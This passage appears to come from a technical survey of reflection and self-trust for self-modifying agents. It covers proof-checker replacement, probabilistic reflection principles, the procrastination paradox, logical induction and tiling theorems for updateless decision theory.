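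Some self-modifying systems do work, because they require a weaker guarantee about their successors. Milawa is a theorem prover that can replace its entire proof checker. As Fallenstein and Kumar describe it, Milawa requires a proof that every sentence the new checker accepts was already provable according to the old one. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis proved in 2014 that Milawa is sound, down to the machine code that runs it. Anyone who trusts the old checker's theorems can trust the new one's. But a parent at the dam that followed Milawa's rule would learn only that its successor's conclusions are provable in the parent's own theory, and would still need reflection to conclude that they are true. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could support a more permissive rule, under which a new checker that is proved sound may prove more than the old one.

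*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a more recent system with a similar restriction. Amin uses "reflection" to mean a program's ability to inspect and modify itself. Her example is a stack of interpreters, each of which runs the program below it and can be changed from below. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but the system accepts it only with a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean. The proof must show that the change is a conservative extension, so that programs that already worked still give the same results.

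In one case, a program changes what happens when a number appears where the interpreter expects a function. With this change, (2 3 4) evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system accepts this change but rejects one that would double every numerical result. A program can also change the rule for accepting changes, if the new rule passes a check one level up. Lean's kernel is outside the stack and does not change. The interpreters never have to prove that what Lean accepts is true, because the people who run them already assume it.

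## Reflection for agents that assign probabilities

An agent that acts only on proofs gets stuck when it can't show that its successor's theorems are true. An agent that acts on probabilities might need to show less, perhaps only that its successor's beliefs are about as reliable as they seem. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a reflection principle of this kind. Tarski had shown that a language can't contain its own truth predicate, and they asked whether it could contain its own probability function instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their answer as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

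### Almost exact self-knowledge

Let P be a function that gives every sentence a probability. Christiano and colleagues call P coherent if it gives contradictions probability 0, gives sentences that are true by logic alone probability 1, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ. If P is coherent, P(φ) is the chance that φ holds in a structure picked at random from some distribution. We also require P to give probability 1 to the axioms of some theory T, such as ZFC.

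Now add a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. So far nothing connects the symbol with the function. P could give φ a probability of 0.9 and still be certain that it gives φ a probability of 0.2. The reflection principle rules this out. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

An agent that assigns probability 0.7 to rain is therefore certain that the probability it assigns lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it doesn't have to be certain that this probability is exactly 0.7.

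This small concession is needed because the principle can't hold in both directions, as *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1".

1. Suppose P(G) is less than 1. By the principle, the agent is certain of this, so it is certain of G. Then P(G) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So P(G) is 1, and the agent is certain that P(G) is less than 1.
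3. If the principle also held in reverse, P(G) really would be less than 1, which is another contradiction.

Without the reverse direction, the argument stops at step 2. The agent is certain of something false, but its probabilities are still coherent.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post from the time of the discovery, uses an easier example, labeled W here: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." W is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%.

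- If P(W) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, so it would be certain of W, and P(W) would be 1.
- If P(W) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain of that too, so it would be certain that W is false, and P(W) would be 0.
- So P(W) is exactly 0.3. No open interval that ends at 0.3 contains this number, so the principle doesn't force the agent to decide on which side of 0.3 its probability lies.

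The agent is certain that its probability for W is above 0.2999 and below 0.3001. But it gives only a 30% chance to that probability being below 0.3, because W is equivalent to the claim that it is.

*How to express self-referential probability* handles such sentences differently, adapting Saul Kripke's theory of truth so that some sentences don't get a definite probability. It also recommends using a truth predicate to state principles about what an agent knows of its own probabilities.

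### Why such an assignment exists

Christiano and colleagues impose the reflection principle as a condition on P, and they then have to show that some P satisfies it. Their proof goes roughly like this:

1. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments for the enlarged language that give T probability 1.
2. For any P in A, list all the true statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b". Let f(P) be the set of assignments in A that are certain of everything on the list.
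3. f(P) is never empty. Take a structure that satisfies T, let the new symbol stand for the actual values of P, and give probability 1 to whatever holds there.
4. We want a P that belongs to f(P), since such a P is certain of the right things about itself.
5. A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that there is one, provided that A and the sets f(P) have suitable shapes and that f respects limits. This last condition means that if P₁, P₂, … approach P, and Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and each Qᵢ is in f(Pᵢ), then Q is in f(P).

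Step 5 depends on the open intervals. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pᵢ(φ) once i is large enough. Each later Qᵢ therefore assigns probability 1 to the value lying between a and b, and so does Q. This would fail with exact values. The numbers 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on are all below 0.3, but their limit is exactly 0.3.

No program can calculate P, because P gives 1 to every theorem of T and 0 to every sentence that T refutes, and no program can separate these two sets. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warned that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved, and that a solution would need a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent that modifies itself.

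### Certain and wrong

The principle is true of P, but P can't assign it probability 1. Suppose the agent were certain of the principle, of the laws of probability and of its own acceptance of T. It could then reason: "If my probability for W were below 0.3, I would be certain of that, so I would be certain of W, and my probability would be 1. So it isn't below 0.3, and W is false." P(W) would then be 0, but we know it is 0.3. The *Walkthrough* reports that one can weaken the principle further, but that it wasn't known whether any interesting version could both be true of P and have probability 1 under P.

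The sentence G causes another problem. The agent is certain that P(G) is less than 1. Since P(G) is in fact 1, the agent is also certain that it is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. No ordinary number is less than 1 and greater than all of these. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this argument to prove that every coherent assignment with the reflection property gives probability zero to the standard theories of arithmetic, the ones that fit the ordinary numbers, so the agent is in effect certain that the numbers include nonstandard ones.

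Endless sequences of theories with full trust had the same defect, which led to the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that Christiano's system is subject to the paradox "in almost the same form" as systems based on proofs. Fallenstein had shown this in a brief technical report, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, which MIRI mentioned in a May 2014 announcement.

In a simple version of the argument, the agent presses the button on day n only if it is less than 99% sure that someone will press it after day n. Let L(n) be the sentence "someone presses the button after day n".

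1. Suppose P(L(n + 1)) is below 0.99. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain of this, so it is certain that it will press the button on day n + 1. Then P(L(n)) is 1.
2. Suppose instead that P(L(n + 1)) is at least 0.99. Since L(n + 1) implies L(n), P(L(n)) is at least 0.99 too.
3. So P(L(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n, and the agent never presses the button.

Every day the agent is at least 99% sure that someone will press the button later, but nobody ever does. Lowering the threshold to 50% or even 1% wouldn't help, because the same reasoning still works.

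*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a similar argument for a construction derived from Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it may answer at random in borderline cases. It can consistently report both that the button is certain to be pressed eventually and that no agent will press it.

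### What happens to Löb's theorem

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They take this to mean that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason this way. They add that Armstrong didn't show that any such agent would approve its successors.

Löb's proof fails if we read □φ as "my probability for φ is at least 90%". Provability of provability would then become "if my probability for φ is at least 90%, I am certain that it is at least 90%". The reflection principle gives us this only with a margin, such as "if my probability is at least 91%, I am certain that it is above 90%". The sentence D in Löb's proof is equivalent to "if my probability for D is at least 90%, then φ". Because of the margin, the proof can derive φ only from the assumption that the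 probability of D is at least 91%. This result is weaker than D, so the proof can't go on to establish D.

Löb's theorem itself also fails. T proves that 0 = 1 is false, so the agent gives 0 = 1 a probability of 0 and is certain that this probability is below 90%. It is therefore certain of "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held, the agent would have to accept 0 = 1.

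This example is less encouraging than it looks because, like Rosser's predicate, it gives reflection for a sentence that T refutes, while the parent at the dam needs reflection for sentences it hasn't settled. Montague's argument still applies to unsettled sentences. Let H be equivalent to "my probability for H is below 90%", and suppose the agent is certain that if its probability for H is at least 90%, then H is true.

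1. If the probability is at least 90%, then H is true, and so the probability is below 90%. The agent concludes that the probability is below 90%.
2. That is what H amounts to, so the agent is certain of H, and P(H) is 1.
3. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that P(H) is above 90%. This contradicts step 1.

So the agent can't be certain that everything it is 90% sure of is true. It has no reason to want that certainty, since it should expect one in ten such claims to be false. A more sensible kind of trust is that if the agent learned that it would later be 90% sure of φ, it would be about 90% sure of φ now.

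### A market in sentences

Christiano's agent is already certain of every theorem of T. A real program finds theorems one at a time and has to guess about the rest. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for such guesses and found a program that meets it.

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs. Since nobody can avoid losing money to such a bookmaker, Garrabrant and colleagues require only that there be a limit to the agent's losses against a bookmaker whose calculations are reasonably fast.

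They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. On day n, the agent sets the price of a share in φ at Pₙ(φ), between $0 and $1. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly lists the theorems of T. A trader is a program that computes what to buy and sell each day from the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if it can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

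A trader's holdings on day n have a total value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects words like "and" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. An agent whose probabilities are such a market's prices is called a logical inductor.

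A program can meet this criterion by simulating more and more traders, capping their losses, and each day finding prices at which their combined trades can gain only a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. Another fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if each trader's orders change continuously with the price. This condition rules out a trader who buys at every price below 30 cents and switches abruptly to selling at 30. Christiano's open intervals serve a similar purpose. The program is far too slow for practical use.

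Garrabrant and colleagues derive the inductor's other properties from the criterion. For example, if a fast program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, the price Pₙ(φₙ) approaches $1, however hard the theorems are to prove. If the price kept falling to 95 cents or less, a trader could buy a share, wait for the prover to confirm the theorem, collect $1 and then buy the next share. The trader would gain at least 5 cents each time, endlessly, and never risk more than a dollar.

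This implies that if T is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, Pₙ("no proof of 0 = 1 from T has f(n) symbols or fewer") approaches 1 as n increases. T proves each of these statements, though perhaps only with an extremely long proof, and each is short to write down because it contains a program for f instead of the number f(n). A logical inductor learns to assign them high probability by day n, even if their proofs have not yet been found. Its probability for Con(T), the general statement that T is consistent, does not approach 1, because its limiting probability for any sentence that T neither proves nor refutes is strictly between 0 and 1.

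A logical inductor also assigns accurate probabilities to statements about its own current probabilities, within a margin that shrinks to zero. If Pₙ(φₙ) is inside an interval by more than the margin, the inductor gives the statement that it is inside a probability near 1, and if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside by more than the margin, a probability near 0. The price of a sentence like "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 30 cents" approaches 30 cents as n grows. If the price stayed well below that, the sentences would be true and a trader would make money by buying them, and if it stayed well above, they would be false and a trader would make money by selling them.

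### Trusting tomorrow's prices

Let f(n) be some day later than n, and let Eₙ be the inductor's expectation on day n. For any sequence of sentences that a fast program can write down, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)) approaches 0.

Today's probability for φₙ is close to the probability that the inductor expects to assign it on day f(n), provided that a program can compute f(n) by about day f(n). Van Fraassen's reflection principle for credences requires the same match, and here it follows from the criterion.

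As a numerical example of the trading argument, suppose that the price of φₙ is repeatedly at least 5 cents below the inductor's expectation of its price on day f(n).

1. On day n, the trader buys a share in φₙ. It also sells a contract that pays whatever the price of φₙ is on day f(n). The trader can build this contract, to the nearest cent, from small bets on sentences such as "the price on day f(n) is above 42 cents". It has at least 5 cents left over.
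2. On day f(n), φₙ has some price q. The trader sells its share for q.
3. Once the theorem prover has confirmed the price, the trader pays q on the contract. Apart from rounding, it keeps the 5 cents.
4. It starts again only after it has settled the previous trade, so its possible losses stay small while its gains add up without limit.

If φₙ were repeatedly too expensive, the trader could do the opposite. Neither pattern can continue forever in a market that meets the criterion.

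The theorem called self-trust concerns what the inductor would think if it knew its later price. Choose a probability p, such as 0.9. Let w be 1 if P_f(n)(φₙ) is clearly above p and 0 if it is at or below p, with a smooth change in between. Then

Eₙ(w × φₙ) is at least p × Eₙ(w), apart from an error that approaches 0,

where φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. So among the cases in which the inductor will be more than 90% sure of φₙ, it expects φₙ to be true at least about 90% of the time. To see why, consider a contract that pays w × (φₙ − p). By day f(n), w is a known number, and it is above 0 only if φₙ costs more than p. The contract is then worth at least nothing, so if it kept having a clearly negative price on day n, a trader could buy it and sell it later at a profit.

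Philosophers have long argued about whether betting arguments support van Fraassen's principle. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) describe critics who say these arguments implausibly assume that people are certain of their own credences. Zollman and Dorst find that the disagreement depends on whether people who lack this certainty are known to act reliably on their credences. This question hardly arises for a logical inductor, because its credences are the prices at which its traders buy and sell.

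### Beliefs about actions nobody takes

Self-trust is close to what the parent at the dam was missing. If its successor will be 99% sure that the water stays low, the parent can now be about 99% sure too, without seeing the successor's reasons. But this guarantee applies only in the long run, since the errors approach 0 as n grows and the theorem doesn't limit how large they are today. It also covers only the inductor's own later prices, so it doesn't apply to a successor that gets its probabilities from a different program.

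A deeper difficulty is that the parent has to compare actions, including some it won't take. If nobody opens gate 3, no trader can collect on a bet about what would have happened if someone had. A bad estimate for gate 3 can therefore persist and keep the gate closed.

A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found a case of this kind for Christiano's system. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) is below 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. An agent can choose A, which pays $10 if G is false and nothing otherwise, or B, which pays $5. A's expected payoff is $9, so the agent should choose A. But there seems to be a coherent P with the reflection property that assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing B. Since choosing A then has probability 0, the reflection principle doesn't restrict the probabilities conditional on that choice. Conditional on the agent choosing A, P can therefore make G more likely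 than not. This puts A's expected payoff below $5, so the agent chooses B, which is consistent with P.

### When an agent leaves its successor alone

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions: one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other. They study agents that maximise expected utility, and say that a design tiles if earlier versions trust later ones in this sense.

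Many familiar designs don't tile. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, you get $100, but only if the predictor thinks you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent refuses, because paying would only lose it $10. An agent that foresees this would rewrite itself before the toss so that it pays.

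Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. The agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations, so it pays. Dai's UDT 1.0 chooses the response to each possible observation separately, which can lead to poor coordination, while UDT 1.1 chooses all the responses at once. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.0 agent may press red because it expects to press red the other time.

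UDT 1.1 can easily be shown to tile if the environment is fair, meaning that it rewards what an agent does and not how its code is written. Any policy that involves self-modification then leads to the same outward behaviour as some policy without it, so the two are equally good. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every decision, so no agent has to trust another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for a way for an agent to trust its successor even when it can't predict what the successor will do.

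UDT 1.0 is closer to that. Demski and colleagues first prove that it tiles if the environment is fair and the agent's separate choices never fall into a coordination trap. But that assumption nearly amounts to saying that the agent already considers its own decisions good. Their main theorem makes the agent reason about its decision rule instead, in an approach inspired by work that Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen did as interns at MIRI. An earlier form of the theorem, which is easier to follow, has these assumptions:

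| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force further modifications |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later response is worth the same as acting normally and having the later agent choose that response anyway |
| Faith in argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whatever my rule picks later" as from any particular later action it could name |
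| Action coordination | The agent is certain that fixing one of its responses doesn't change which other response is best |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows its rule, though it needn't know which actions the rule picks |

Suppose the parent at the dam can weld gate 3 shut today, which would force tomorrow's agent to leave it closed.

1. By fairness, welding is worth the same as only pretending to weld, if the parent also assumes that tomorrow's agent will leave the gate closed.
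2. This is worth no more than pretending to weld and having tomorrow's agent take the best action the parent can name.
3. By faith in argmax, that is worth no more than pretending to weld and having tomorrow's agent take whatever action the rule picks in that situation.
4. By action coordination, the pretence doesn't affect what the rule picks.
5. The parent already knows that tomorrow's agent follows the rule, so it is no longer assuming anything extra. Welding is worth no more than pretending to weld and leaving tomorrow's agent alone.

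Faith in argmax serves as the reflection principle here. A parent that relied on proofs had to reason from "my successor will have proved that this is safe" to "this is safe", whereas this parent has to reason from "my successor will calculate that this is best" to "this is at least as good as anything I could choose now".

Suppose the parent values opening gate 1 at 60 and gate 2 at 50, and thinks tomorrow's calculation is equally likely to favour either. If the result wouldn't change the parent's estimates, leaving the choice open is worth only 55, and the parent would rather force gate 1. Faith in argmax requires the choice to be worth at least 60. It therefore assumes that the parent already trusts the calculation enough to treat a result favouring gate 2 as evidence that gate 2 is better than it had thought.

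Demski and colleagues' main theorem uses a version of the assumption for pairs of choices, which they consider an improvement but still call rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, which almost violates the requirement that the parent not have to predict its successor. They describe their results as mathematical sketches. The proofs involve expectations about the agent's own expectations, and Demski and colleagues suggest handling these without contradiction by using Christiano's framework, although it can't feasibly be computed.

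### Replacing faith with logical induction

Logical induction supports faith in argmax if today's estimate for each gate equals the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. The better of tomorrow's two estimates is then at least as high, on average, as the better of today's. But the self-trust theorems establish that equality only for quantities the market can price, and the value of an action nobody takes may not be one of them.

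Demski and colleagues describe further obstacles to combining logical induction with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. The researchers want an agent that combines the two to act as if it had learned from its later computation whenever that is an advantage.

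In a variant of the coin puzzle, the coin may be biased, and you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and pay. Updateless decision theory gets both cases right when the uncertainty is about coins, but nobody has yet worked out how to do the same when it is about the results of calculations.

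To plan for everything it might come to believe, the agent needs probabilities for its possible future price lists. Getting them is also a problem, because a sentence that states a whole list is much longer than any the inductor has priced so far. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these long sentences. One requires today's price for φ to equal the average of its prices in tomorrow's possible lists, which makes each day's change in prices look like ordinary learning from evidence. But an agent can satisfy the rules by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, so Demski and colleagues consider them incomplete.

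In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto tried to add enough conditions to logical induction to define an updateless agent. Demski and colleagues say that the resulting decision theory wasn't very good and didn't lead to a tiling theorem. They now conjecture that a few more conditions would be enough. One of these, which Soto suggested, is that an agent that believes a general statement should believe each of its cases to the same degree, even cases too long for the agent to have assigned them probabilities.
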